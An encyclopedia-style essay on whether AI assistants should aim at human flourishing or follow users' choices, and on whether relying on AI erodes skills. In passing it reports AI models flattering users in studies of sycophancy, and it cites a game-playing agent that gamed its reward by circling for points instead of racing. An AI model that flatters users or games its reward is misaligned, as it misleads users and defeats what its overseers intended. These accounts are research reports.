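# Should AI serve human flourishing, and does relying on it weaken human capacities?

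## What flourishing and cognitive offloading mean

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, write text and work through problems. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than a billion people using such systems every month. Philosophers, psychologists and AI developers disagree about what the systems should serve. Some want them to aim at human flourishing, meaning a life that goes well as a whole, with health, happiness, meaning, character and close relationships. Others want them to do what their users choose. A related dispute is whether people who hand memory, navigation, skill and judgement to machines lose abilities worth keeping.

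Both disputes arise even over homework. A student has an algebra problem due in the morning. She types it into an assistant, copies down the correct answer and goes to bed happy. She got what she asked for and would rate the answer highly, but she learned nothing, and next month she will sit an exam without the assistant. Whether the assistant served her well depends partly on what makes a life good for the person living it. It also depends on the empirical question of how much worse she will do in that exam than if she hadn't used the assistant.

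### Four accounts of a good life

Philosophers usually discuss flourishing under the name "well-being", meaning what is good for a person in itself and not just as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of well-being into three standard families: hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. It treats perfectionism as a kind of objective list theory, but perfectionists have their own reason to care about the student's abilities, so their view is worth considering separately.

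Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give a person any experience she liked, such as writing a great novel, while she in fact wrote nothing. Nozick thought that plugging in for life would be a big mistake, which suggests that people want more than experiences. Hedonists can reply that people have this intuition because they get more pleasure from activities they value for their own sake, so believing that real achievement matters makes their lives more pleasant. A hedonist would call the student's evening a good one, but would subtract any misery the exam and its consequences later bring.

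Desire theorists say that a person's life goes well to the extent that she actually gets what she wants, so the experience machine is not a counterexample to their view. Economists took up the idea because choices reveal preferences, and preferences are easier to rank than feelings. Derek Parfit challenged simple versions of the theory with the case of a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning. If every satisfied desire adds to well-being, addiction to this drug is a benefit. Some desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, and others ask what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. The simple version implies that the assistant gave the student exactly what was good for her, while a theorist who gives more weight to her wish to become an engineer may conclude that the assistant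 set her back.

Objective list theorists think that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people in a way that neither pleasure nor desire explains. Critics find this elitist because it implies that something can be good for a person who neither enjoys nor wants it. One response is a hybrid view, in which the items on the list benefit only people who enjoy or want them. Another is to add autonomy to the list, meaning a person's ability to form, examine and act on her own aims. A theorist who lists knowledge would say that the student missed something good for her, even if she never notices.

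*Problems for Perfectionism* (Bradford, 2016) defines perfectionism as the view that well-being consists in developing characteristically human capacities. Its main advantage over a plain list of goods is that a perfectionist can explain why knowledge and friendship belong together, while a list theorist may only be able to enumerate them. Its weak point is explaining why developing human nature should be valuable at all. Bradford calls this the "deep problem", though she argues that every theory of well-being needs the same sort of justification. For a perfectionist, the student lost out that evening however she does in the exam, because she did not use her own powers of reasoning.

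So hedonists and desire theorists can fault the evening only if it leads to later pain or frustrates a wish, while list theorists and perfectionists can fault it without any such consequence. None of these views requires interfering. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person can hold a very demanding view of the good life and still reject all paternalism, meaning any steering or overriding of people's choices for their own good.

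### Measuring flourishing

Survey researchers need something they can measure before philosophers settle any of this. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele (2017), in *On the promotion of human flourishing*, described flourishing as a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good. He argued that most people, whatever else they believe, would accept that it requires doing well in at least five domains:

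- happiness and life satisfaction
- mental and physical health
- meaning and purpose
- character and virtue
- close social relationships

He chose domains that people generally value as ends in themselves and that nearly everyone wants. He then added financial and material stability, which helps the other goods last but is not an end in itself. His questionnaire has two questions for each domain, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10. He proposed adding up the answers, but admitted that he had no clear way to weight one domain against another. Most of the questions come from existing surveys. Those on character are new, and one asks whether the respondent can always give up some happiness now for greater happiness later.

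VanderWeele argues that asking people how satisfied they are is not enough to measure flourishing. A person may feel satisfied with life and yet be depraved, friendless or wholly dependent on narcotics, and few would say that such a person flourishes. His later definition, quoted in *Exploring associations of three evaluative subjective wellbeing measures*, describes flourishing as the "relative attainment" of the good state and includes the contexts in which a person lives. The approach has since grown beyond one questionnaire, and VanderWeele now helps to lead *The Global Flourishing Study* (2025). It follows more than 200,000 people in 22 countries.

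VanderWeele's domains include neither knowledge nor skill. He treats education as one of four common pathways to flourishing, alongside family, work and religious community. His measure would therefore reflect the student's lost algebra only through its effects, for example on her later work or her sense of purpose. A perfectionist would count the loss directly. Anyone who claims that AI damages flourishing by weakening human capacities has to say whether the damage is the loss itself or its effects.

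### What ratings record

The usual training signal for an AI assistant is much narrower than VanderWeele's questionnaire. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text, show people two or more of its answers to the same request, and ask which is better. They use many of these comparisons to build a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then adjust the assistant so that its answers score well on that prediction. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some newer methods drop the second model and train on the comparisons directly. Laukkonen and colleagues note that the technique does not favour any value system, so if raters consistently preferred patient teaching, the assistant would drift towards it. But a rater judges an answer soon after reading it, so she cannot know how a student will do on next month's exam, or would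 have done with a hint instead of the solution. Ratings therefore record what people like at the time, which may or may not be good for them. Developers also use other methods, including training on written principles and on traits such as honesty, but Laukkonen and colleagues find that current versions lean towards preventing harm and do less to promote anything good.

### Handing over mental work

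Psychologists call what the student did cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as using physical action to change what a task requires a person to process, in order to reduce mental demand. Their examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026) explain in *Get the unbalance right* that some offloading changes the world, like writing a note, while some leaves it as it was, like counting on one's fingers. People also offload onto each other. Armitage and Redshaw (2024), in *Can you help me?*, note that humans relied on others for reminders, ideas and expertise long before they had devices.

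Cognitive offloading is not harmful by definition. Writing a shopping list is offloading, and few people mind not having to memorize the items. An AI assistant differs from a shopping list or a calculator in how much of a task it can take over. A calculator does the arithmetic, but the student still has to decide what to calculate. An assistant can also make that decision and write out the reasoning.

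Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, describe several ways a student might use AI on a maths problem. She might have it submit an answer for her, solve the problem so that she can review the solution, or give an explanation along with the solution. She might also ask only for a suggestion about how to begin. Cash and colleagues expect these uses to affect her differently, because each leaves her with a different share of the thinking. A finding about "AI use" that lumps them together is hard to interpret.

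### What a person can lose

Cash and colleagues also distinguish skills from basic cognitive abilities, which people tend to conflate in public debate. A skill is a learned ability to do a particular kind of task, such as arithmetic or flying an aircraft. A basic cognitive ability is a general mental capacity, such as working memory (holding information in mind while using it) or selective attention. Many skills draw on the same basic abilities. Knowledge, which differs from both, is information that a person has learned through study or experience and can retrieve from memory.

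The distinction between losing a skill and losing general mental ability matters because there is more reason to worry about the first. People acquire skills through practice, so a machine that takes over the practice threatens the skill fairly directly. Showing that a student's working memory has shrunk would take a different kind of test from showing that she cannot factor a quadratic without help. The title question of Cash and colleagues' paper, whether AI is making people stupid, could therefore have different answers for algebra and general mental ability.

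Never gaining a skill is also different from losing one. The student in the example fails to acquire algebra. An accountant who could once prepare a tax return by hand, but cannot after ten years of using software, has suffered skill decay, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Medical writers call the student's problem "never-skilling" and the accountant's "deskilling". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* takes both terms from Berzin and Topol, along with "mis-skilling", which means acquiring a distorted skill by absorbing a machine's errors. It also cautions against sorting people too neatly into novices and experts, because a doctor with long experience may be in much the same position as a trainee when she meets a condition she hardly knows.

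Testing for skill decay requires some record of what people could do before they used the tool, whereas a study of skill acquisition can start with people who do not yet have the skill. In either case, people's own reports may be unreliable. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, raise the possibility that AI assistance does both without users being aware of it. Their paper was theoretical, and they noted that there was still little research on how AI assistants affect users' skills.

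### Three scores, and which difference counts as harm

Any study of whether a tool weakens its users needs to measure how well people perform with the tool, how well they perform without it afterwards, and how well comparable people perform who never had it. Leaving out any of these measurements makes it easy to draw the wrong conclusion.

In an invented example, a class practises algebra with an assistant and gets 90 problems out of 100 right. The teacher then takes the assistant away and sets a test, and the class gets 60. A similar class that practised without an assistant gets 70 on the same test. The first class's 90 included the assistant's help, so it doesn't measure what those students could do alone. If they had practised without the assistant, they would have scored about 70 on the test, so the harm is 10 points. The other 20 points of the fall from 90 to 60 come from losing the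 assistant's help, which is a real inconvenience but not a loss of skill.

The size of the fall can mislead even about whether there was any harm. Suppose the scores of 90 and 70 stay the same and only the first class's unaided score changes:

| With the assistant | Unaided, after using it | Never had it | Fall when the assistant goes | Effect on unaided performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 10 points worse |
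| 90 | 70 | 70 | 20 | none |
| 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | 5 points better |

The students in the bottom row do much worse once the assistant is gone, but they learned more with it than they would have without it. A study that reported only the scores of 90 and 75 would make a good tutor look harmful. Reporting only the 90, as a demonstration of a new product might, invites the opposite mistake of concluding that the students have become good at algebra. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (2021) avoids both mistakes by separating the question of how people perform while they offload from the question of how well they later remember the offloaded material. Cash and colleagues interpret an experiment on school mathematics in the same way, comparing students who had lost access to AI with students who never had it.

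The result then depends on whether the people who never had the tool are comparable to those who did. Researchers get closest to comparable groups by assigning people to the tool at random. When they cannot, they often compare the same people before and after the tool arrives, but anything else that changed in the meantime can then be mistaken for an effect of the tool. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists explanations that this design cannot rule out, including general trends over time, changes in the mix of patients, and the season.

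The comparison group must also have spent its time as the tool's users would have without the tool. The similar class in the example practised algebra by hand. The student with the problem due in the morning should expect to lose something by copying the answer if she would otherwise have worked it out by hand. If she would have left the page blank, she should be compared with other students who leave it blank, and she may have lost nothing relative to them.

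## The case that AI should aim at human flourishing

*Positive Alignment*, by Laukkonen and colleagues, makes the fullest argument that AI design should aim at flourishing. Laukkonen and colleagues work at universities and at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but write in a personal capacity. "Alignment" means getting AI systems to act on human intentions and goals. Most people who work on it try to prevent harm, for example by training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon. Laukkonen and colleagues call this negative alignment and credit it with raising the share of harmful requests that models reject from almost none in the first large language models to more than 97 percent. They want to add positive alignment, under which a system stays safe and also actively supports human and ecological flourishing, in forms that users and communities choose.

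### Why preventing harm may not be enough

Safety rules specify what a system should avoid, but not what good help looks like. The assistant that solved the student's algebra problem broke no such rule, since its answer was correct and put nobody in danger. If she uses it this way every evening for a year, she may never learn algebra, yet no single evening's use would set off a safety filter. A developer could add a rule about homework, then one about essays. Laukkonen and colleagues call this approach "whack-a-mole", because developers address problems one at a time, sometimes only after the damage is done.

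They also argue that what users prefer often differs from what is good for them. People may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more often than human advisers did, even when a user described deceiving or manipulating someone. It also reported two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to a flattering model were less inclined to act for other people's benefit, yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Training a model on ratings like these will make it more flattering unless another part of the training counteracts this. The experiments measured intentions rather than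 how participants' lives went afterwards, so they show a gap between ratings and willingness to help others, which is probably one part of a good life.

The philosopher John Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, objects to preferences on moral grounds as well. He criticizes a view he attributes to the AI scientist Stuart Russell, that the right act is whichever best fulfils human preferences overall. On that view, the preferences of enough bloodthirsty Roman spectators could outweigh a few Christians' preference not to be fed to the lions. Preferences may also express racism or rest on false information, and people who live under oppression may learn to want very little. Tasioulas acknowledges that some philosophers defend amended versions of the theory. A version that counts only informed desires, for instance, can exclude those that rest on mistakes, but a person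 who has adapted to oppression may know all the facts and still want very little.

Preferences also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that developers collect preference comparisons at one time, and the model keeps following them even as its users and the world change.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people who rate answers for a developer judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless by some standard of what a good assistant does, rather than reporting what they want for themselves. Training therefore already serves a standard that somebody chose. The paper proposes choosing such standards openly, to suit the system's social role, with everyone affected taking part. Laukkonen and colleagues adopt the idea and say that an AI tutor should follow the professional ethics of teaching. Such a tutor would give the student a hint instead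 of a solution, and designing it that way would not require a theory of flourishing. Standards for particular roles are therefore an alternative to aiming at flourishing as well as a way of doing so.

Laukkonen and colleagues also deny that a system limited to safety is neutral. Such a system may help a user run a factory farm more efficiently, which implies a view about how much animal suffering matters. Its refusal to help build a bomb looks neutral because hardly anyone objects. They are right that developers cannot avoid choosing values, but that doesn't mean developers should choose ambitious ones. A company could limit itself to a short, published list of values that people with very different ideas of the good life can accept. Laukkonen and colleagues concede that harm prevention has clearer tests of success and attracts wider agreement.

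Their last argument is that agents, which take actions on a user's behalf over long periods, can go wrong in many more ways than chatbots. Developers could make a fair attempt at listing the bad answers a chatbot might give, but nobody can list all of an agent's possible failures beforehand. Laukkonen and colleagues expect a system with a positive aim to behave well in situations that no rule covers. That is a prediction about how models generalize, and such a system could also carry a slightly wrong idea of the good into all those situations.

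### The comparison with psychology

For most of the twentieth century, psychologists focused on diagnosing and treating mental illness. They could test for depression but not for a good life, since a person with no disorder may still have no friends or purpose. Positive psychologists then developed measures of well-being, virtue and purpose, and ways to raise all three above the ordinary level. Laukkonen and colleagues think AI research has reached a similar point. They cite studies in which positive psychology reduced psychiatric symptoms, and suggest that a model with a good goal might likewise avoid flattery without a rule against it.

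They illustrate the idea with attractors. In the mathematics of changing systems, an attractor is a state towards which a system tends to settle, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. Here the marble is a model, and it rolls over a landscape of possible behaviours in which some hollows are failures, such as manipulation or biased answers. Safety rules are like hills that turn the marble away from those hollows, but they don't guide it towards anything better. It can come to rest anywhere on a wide plain of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe", such as the copied algebra. Positive alignment would add good hollows on the far side of the plain, different ones for different contexts, so that the marble settles there and stays clear of the failures.

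This picture explains the proposal but is not evidence for it. Laukkonen and colleagues present the protective effect as a possibility, and the psychological studies support it only weakly. When a sense of purpose protects someone from depression, both belong to the same person, but with AI the good life is the user's and the failure is the model's. A model trained to make its users' lives go well would probably flatter them more if its developer could measure success only by how pleased they seem.

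### Doctors and lawyers

Laukkonen and colleagues also compare a good assistant to a doctor or a lawyer. A doctor does more than carry out her patient's instructions, because her job is to promote his health. People hire a lawyer for her judgement as well as her labour. The patient or client still makes the final choice, and Laukkonen and colleagues call this arrangement "scaffolded autonomy". An assistant built this way might tell the student that copying won't prepare her for the exam and offer her a hint. If she still wanted the solution, the assistant would give it to her.

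The comparison is a good argument that expert guidance can respect a person's choices. But patients have other reasons to trust a doctor besides her expertise. She treats one patient at a time and can examine him and read his history. She has a professional duty to put his interests first, and a regulator can take away her licence if she doesn't. An assistant often knows little more than what the user has typed. Its developer earns money when people come back, and *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* warns that users' preference for flattery gives developers a perverse incentive to supply it. A doctor with a mistaken idea of the good life can mislead only her own patients, whereas a developer can build the same mistake into a system that millions of people use.

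A doctor's authority is also limited to health. Her patients come to her for it and mostly agree on what it is, whereas there is no equivalent licence in living well. A lawyer usually takes her client's aim as given and advises on how to reach it. These professions are therefore good models for an assistant that gives expert advice towards a goal the user brings, but they offer less support for an assistant with views about which goals the user should have.

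Laukkonen and colleagues propose building some of the missing institutions. Governments could set broad outcomes and license private regulators to enforce them, and auditors could check whether a model upholds the values it is supposed to serve. The researchers acknowledge that AI developers and governments have tried few such arrangements at scale.

### A target that users write themselves

Positive alignment comes with four conditions, which should stop it from becoming one company's idea of the good life. The system must be pluralistic, able to represent several conceptions of a good life and the trade-offs between them. Authority over it must be "polycentric", or spread among many legitimate bodies such as communities, professional associations and public assemblies. It must be sensitive to context, because what helps a child may not help an adult. Finally, the user must set the aim.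 She can choose a system that just follows instructions or one that holds her to her long-term goals.

Laukkonen and colleagues believe that any attempt to define the good life centrally ends in paternalism or authoritarianism. They also think flourishing is practically impossible to write into a fixed mathematical reward. A developer might reasonably ask what to train the model to do instead.

When the user sets the aim, positive alignment mostly means giving her considered wishes priority over her passing ones. Suppose a student tells her assistant in September that she wants to be an engineer and that it should make her do her own work. In November she is tired and asks for a solution. A model trained only to please her at that moment provides it, while a positively aligned one reminds her of what she said and offers a hint. If she had said in September that she only ever wanted answers,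 both models would give her the solution. This approach is close to the more careful forms of the desire theory of well-being. A perfectionist about well-being would still think the student in the second case was wasting her ability to reason, but the assistant would act on that opinion only if she shared it.

Some users will never write any such instruction, so the developer has to choose a default for them, and that choice brings back the disagreements about flourishing. Joel Thayer, a conservative policy analyst, argues in the Washington Examiner's *AI must serve human flourishing* (2026) that AI policy should promote the nuclear family, keep parents in charge of their children's development and protect the nation. Laukkonen and colleagues write about ecological flourishing and draw on Buddhist and Confucian traditions. Both essays endorse the same slogan, but a developer who followed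 one would build a different assistant from one who followed the other. It may also be unclear who should write the instruction. Laukkonen and colleagues imagine a parent buying a "Homeschooling Alignment Package". If the student is fifteen, her parents may want her to have hints when she wants answers.

Tasioulas raises a difficulty for any such target. He thinks many human values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks every combination of them. Teaching might suit him better than surgery, but there may be no single best profession for him, only several that are no worse than one another. A training process that scores answers, however, has to put them in some order. VanderWeele had a similar problem when he found no clear way to weight his domains of flourishing. A developer could penalize the clearly bad answers and treat the acceptable ones as ties, but her target would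 then do little to guide the choice among acceptable answers. Laukkonen and colleagues make the same complaint about safety rules.

Loose public input has guided training at least once. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public participation in AI, asked a demographically representative group of about a thousand people to draft principles for a model. Developers then trained a model on those principles, and it showed less social bias than before and did equally well on standard tests. Laukkonen and colleagues say that such exercises should now ask directly about flourishing, including which capacities models ought to cultivate in their users. Ordinary people can evidently help to write principles precise enough to train on. A developer can do very little with the word "flourishing" unless it comes with principles like these, a standard for a particular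 role, or an aim the user has declared.

### What people would want if they knew more

Two decades earlier, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a more radical way of looking past people's immediate wishes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly guesses that the diamond is there. It is in box B. Yudkowsky argues that simply handing over box A does not help Fred, and he uses "volition" to mean what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. A friend could tell Fred about box B, hand it to him, or let him make the mistake so that he learns to choose more carefully.

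Yudkowsky's essay is about superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. He proposes that it should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be and had grown up further together. It should act where those extrapolated wishes agree. A strong and settled wish among 10 percent of people could outweigh a weak and confused one among 60 percent, so this differs from a majority vote. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on a website that explains AI theory, gives an example. Nearly everyone would want an AI to stop humanity from being destroyed, but people would not agree on the best pizza toppings, so the AI should act only on the first.

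Yudkowsky deliberately avoids listing the things that make life good. In *What I Think, If Not Why* he contrasts his approach with programming an AI to make people happy. He argues that if programmers gave an AI ten moral principles, people would lose everything that was not among the ten. Human beings have hundreds of drives, and an AI with a short list might protect them from harm but sacrifice their liberty. A developer who trains a model on VanderWeele's domains runs the same risk, because those domains leave out knowledge and skill. Arbital adds that if the ancient Greeks had programmed such a machine, they might have told it to promote glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky would extrapolate people's moral growth as well as their present values. Laukkonen and colleagues would have users and communities keep revising the values themselves.

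They see two further differences from Yudkowsky's proposal. He asks what a superintelligence should do with the future, whereas they are concerned with systems already in use, which many groups with different aims build and adapt. They also do not assume that people's ideas of flourishing would ever converge. Nobody can compute humanity's extrapolated volition, so it cannot guide the training of today's assistants. Arbital itself calls it unsuitable for a first attempt at advanced AI and recommends starting with a system that carries out limited tasks.

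Yudkowsky's remarks about caution do apply to today's assistants, however. He thinks a human helper should do only what her friend would readily agree to once she had explained it, because people guess badly at each other's real wishes and are too fond of interfering. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, she should accept his decision. Yudkowsky suggests that even a superintelligence should need much wider agreement to steer humanity towards something than to prevent something. He imagines a distant future in which people value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody today could understand. That might be a good reason not to destroy cheesecakes now, but it is a poor reason to fill people's lives with them. Later in the essay he doubts whether these rules belong in the AI's initial design, because they could make a bad design too hard to replace. An assistant that guesses at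 a user's interests from a few lines of text is in a weaker position than Fred's friend. It has better grounds for warning the student about her exam than for trying to direct her education.

### Animals, AI minds and successors

Some people, including Laukkonen and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled *Artificial Intelligence for Human Flourishing*, think human flourishing is too narrow a target. They call a strictly human-centred definition "increasingly untenable". Scientists are finding evidence of sentience, the capacity to feel, in more kinds of animal, including some invertebrates. An assistant that helps a farmer earn more by crowding his hens more tightly may serve his flourishing and still do something bad. Laukkonen and colleagues also regard it as an open question whether AI systems could come to have experiences. They favour precaution because people have been catastrophically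 wrong before about who deserves moral concern.

One reply is that an AI system could aim at human flourishing while duties to animals limit how it pursues that aim. Tasioulas separates the question of what makes a life go well from the question of what people owe to others, and he includes animals among those others. Similarly, a doctor aims at her patient's health but may not take a stranger's kidney to restore it. The duties to animals would protect the hens, although the system would not aim to make their lives good.

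Arbital defends a human-only starting point in a different way. Yudkowsky's procedure would consult the extrapolated wishes of all living humans but no other animals. If people would come to care about animals after thinking harder, the procedure should discover that and act on it. Including animals from the outset would be hard to undo if it proved a mistake, and their extrapolated wishes might be appalling. But Arbital admits that both reasons would equally allow the AI's builders to leave out the rest of humanity. It therefore adds a political reason, that animals cannot withdraw their support from the project or fight over who controls it. This may explain how humans could agree on a plan, but it does not show that a hen's pain matters less. Infants and uncontacted tribes have no bargaining power either, and Arbital includes them, partly because ignoring them seems wrong. A defender of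 animals can appeal to the same intuition, and can ask the AI to give weight to animals' welfare without consulting their extrapolated wishes.

According to Arbital, a committed minority would probably protect animals anyway, since most people would gain little from hurting them and a strong wish can outweigh many weak ones. Yet some ways of giving weight to strong wishes also reward spite. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to one bargaining scheme, in which the parties start from a lottery that could make any of them dictator. Suppose that 1 percent of people would create a hell for everyone else, the rest would create a heaven, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For an ordinary person, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. The spiteful 1 percent could demand control of the whole future in return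 for not creating hell. Yudkowsky considers this sufficient reason not to start the bargaining from such a lottery.

Artificial minds would be at even greater risk from a procedure that consults only humans. Arbital considers a world in which 90 percent of people, even after full reflection, would let owners hurt the artificial people they own. It suggests checking the result against the extrapolated wishes of the people who built the AI. If the result failed, the AI would repeat the calculation without the parts of anyone's wishes that would disregard others if given unchecked power. If the new result also failed the check, the AI would shut down. Artificial people would then depend on the builders to care about them.

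A few people go further and think that AI may rightly replace humanity. In his Washington Examiner essay, Thayer attributes this view to Google co-founder Larry Page and says that Page calls his opponents "speciesists" for favouring humankind. Thayer is hostile to the view and does not give Page's reasons, but the word "speciesist" suggests an argument from the same premises as the case for animals. If flourishing matters wherever it occurs, and machines could flourish more than humans do, then preferring a human future looks like prejudice for one's own kind.

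Thayer answers that AI exists to promote human flourishing, but this assumes the point in dispute. A better reply is that machines might feel nothing, in which case replacing humans with them would leave a world in which nobody flourished. Laukkonen and colleagues treat machine sentience as unsettled. Even if machines did have feelings, their interests would not cancel the rights of people already alive. Tasioulas's example of Christians thrown to the lions to please an eager crowd counts equally against sacrificing humans to happier machines. Yudkowsky is open to people creating new kinds of minds or becoming them, but he wants humanity to remain in charge of its own destiny and denies that an AI's programmers have any right to decide that question for everyone else.

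## The case that AI should follow its users' own choices

Yudkowsky denied that an AI's programmers have any right to settle humanity's future for everyone else. Many liberals would say the same about smaller matters, such as whether someone should spend Saturdays betting on football, because they think adults should decide for themselves how to live as long as they don't harm others. On this view, an assistant should help its users do what they have decided to do, even if its developer thinks something else would be better for them.

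### Reasons to leave the good life to users

People who think carefully and in good faith still disagree about how to live. The political philosopher John Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism, and Iason Gabriel, who works at DeepMind, applies it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). Even if a developer discovered the one true theory of morality, evidence and reasoning alone would probably not convince everyone else, so building the theory into an AI system would still impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel thinks that with powerful technology this could end in domination. He would look instead for principles that people can accept for different reasons. One person may accept human rights because she thinks life is sacred, and another because he thinks citizens have a contract with the state. His argument is a modern form of liberal neutrality,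 the principle that institutions with power over people of many faiths and philosophies should not favour one contested idea of the good life.

Rawls was writing about states, which can tax and imprison people who never agreed to their principles. An AI assistant can't do either, and hardly anyone objects to a meditation app for being Buddhist. Neutrality matters more when people can't easily avoid a system, for example because their school, employer or welfare office uses it.

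Following users' own choices also matters more when a few companies supply nearly everyone. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) argued that custom was the main obstacle to human progress. He wanted people to have the widest scope for unusual ways of living, so that others could see which of them deserved to become customs. He thought liberty was the only unfailing source of improvement, because it gives a society as many independent centres of improvement as it has individuals. If a handful of developers each built a view of the good life into an assistant, and a billion people came to live by those views, there would be far fewer of these centres. Good intentions would not remove the problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, points out that even developers with a public-spirited mission have to raise capital and obey governments. An AI meant to serve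 all of humanity impartially would more likely produce what the paper calls a "tyranny of creator values".

A person also usually knows more about his own situation than a designer does. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein stresses this part of Mill's case in *Liberal AI* (2026). An outsider has to rely on general assumptions about people, which may not fit a particular person. Mill compared lives to coats and boots, which fit a man only if they are made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from.

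Modern evidence supports Mill on how much people differ. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2025) describes studies of well-meant interventions that suited some people and not others. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people who struggle with it, although the second group needs more help. Reports on home energy use save households money on average, but some people would pay not to receive them. In one large sample, the average person would have paid about a dollar to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. So an intervention can change behaviour in the right direction on average and still leave many people worse off.

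Sunstein draws a hopeful conclusion from these findings because AI could tailor its advice to each person. An assistant that has read a man's bank statements may know his spending better than he does. The argument that users should choose because they know their own situation best weakens as assistants learn more about them.

Mill had another reason for letting people choose, which would hold even if the assistant knew best. Brendan McCord, in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, accuses Sunstein of neglecting it. Mill believed that people exercise judgement and moral preference only when they make choices, and that these powers grow with use, as muscles do. A car buyer who accepts a perfect recommendation misses the practice she would have got from weighing the options herself, even if she would have picked a worse car. Mill also held that, for anyone with a tolerable amount of common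 sense and experience, his own way of arranging his life is best simply "because it is his own mode". He did not extend this to the young, who he thought should first learn from other people's experience, so it offers little support for an AI doing a fifteen-year-old's algebra because she asks it to.

The idea that choosing makes a life better is itself a view of the good life, and some people reject it. Mill contrasted it with a Calvinist ideal in which human goodness consists in obedience. A developer who makes users decide everything for themselves because deciding is good for them has sided with Mill and is no longer neutral. Sunstein, in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, adds that people often don't want to choose, and that forcing them to overrides their wishes. An assistant that followed its users' choices would therefore let them hand over a decision when they wanted to.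 Liberals who rely on neutrality have to accept this, but those who rely on Mill's argument that people need practice at choosing have a reason to resist it.

### Six things an assistant could follow

It is often unclear what a user has chosen. Suppose a man tells his AI assistant on Monday that he wants to quit gambling, then on Saturday asks it for betting tips on that afternoon's matches. Gabriel distinguishes six targets that a developer might give an AI system, and the assistant would treat this man differently depending on which one it was given.

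| Target | What the assistant would do on Saturday |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Give him tips, exactly as he asked |
| Expressed intentions | Work out what he means by the request, probably that he wants to win money this afternoon, and choose tips to suit |
| Revealed preferences | Infer from his record of weekly bets that he likes betting, and offer tips, perhaps before he asks |
| Informed preferences | Do what he would want if he knew the odds and reasoned well, which may mean no tips |
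| Interests | Decline and help him stay away from betting, even if he had never mentioned quitting |
| Values | Do what it morally ought to do by his own standards or his society's, so the answer depends on those standards |

Following instructions literally can go wrong even when nobody has a weakness to overcome. Gabriel describes an AI agent that learned to maximize its score in a boat-racing computer game by going in circles to collect points, never finishing the race. An agent that followed its developers' intentions would have raced. But intentions can be irrational or rest on false beliefs. They can also conflict, as when the gambler intends both to quit and to win this afternoon.

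Revealed preferences are those people show in their behaviour. A system can observe them without asking, but the same behaviour can reflect many different wants. A man who bets every Saturday may love football, need money or have an addiction, and his betting record alone can't show which. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that developers rely heavily on what users choose or click, although researchers increasingly agree that this isn't enough.

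We can correct for the gambler's mistakes by asking what he would want if he were informed. If he bets because he believes he is due a win, he might stop once he understood probability. But Gabriel points out that David Hume thought full information and good reasoning are compatible with any aim, including self-destructive ones. The gambler could know exactly how much he will lose and still want to bet.

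An assistant that served the gambler's interests would avoid helping him harm himself. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about what is in a person's interest than about most moral questions, since nearly everyone includes health, security and relationships. But Gabriel also includes autonomy. If it is in the gambler's interest to run his own life, refusing him betting tips also harms him in one way, and the assistant has to weigh that harm against protecting his savings.

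Gabriel prefers values because they allow a developer to combine the user's direction with limits on it. Mill's harm principle, for example, leaves people free to do as they like unless they harm others. It counts against giving the gambler tips if he is betting money that his children need for food, but not if he is betting spare cash. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues that Gabriel defines values too vaguely for a developer to use. It defines a person's values more narrowly, as the criteria he uses in making choices, excluding those that are only means to something else. An assistant could then ask the gambler about a choice he was proud of. He might describe a Saturday when he skipped the match to keep a promise to his daughter, which would be more informative than the word "family" on a list.

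Under three of these targets, the assistant would probably give him his tips. A liberal who thinks the assistant should honour what he said on Monday needs to explain why Monday's wish counts for more than Saturday's, without appealing to what is good for him.

### Objections to following choices

People who have had few opportunities may learn to want little, as the previous section showed. An assistant that gives them only what they ask for may help keep their opportunities limited. But it could tell them about opportunities they have never considered, such as a scholarship, without pushing them to pursue any. Their limited wants are therefore a better reason for it to volunteer information than to override their requests.

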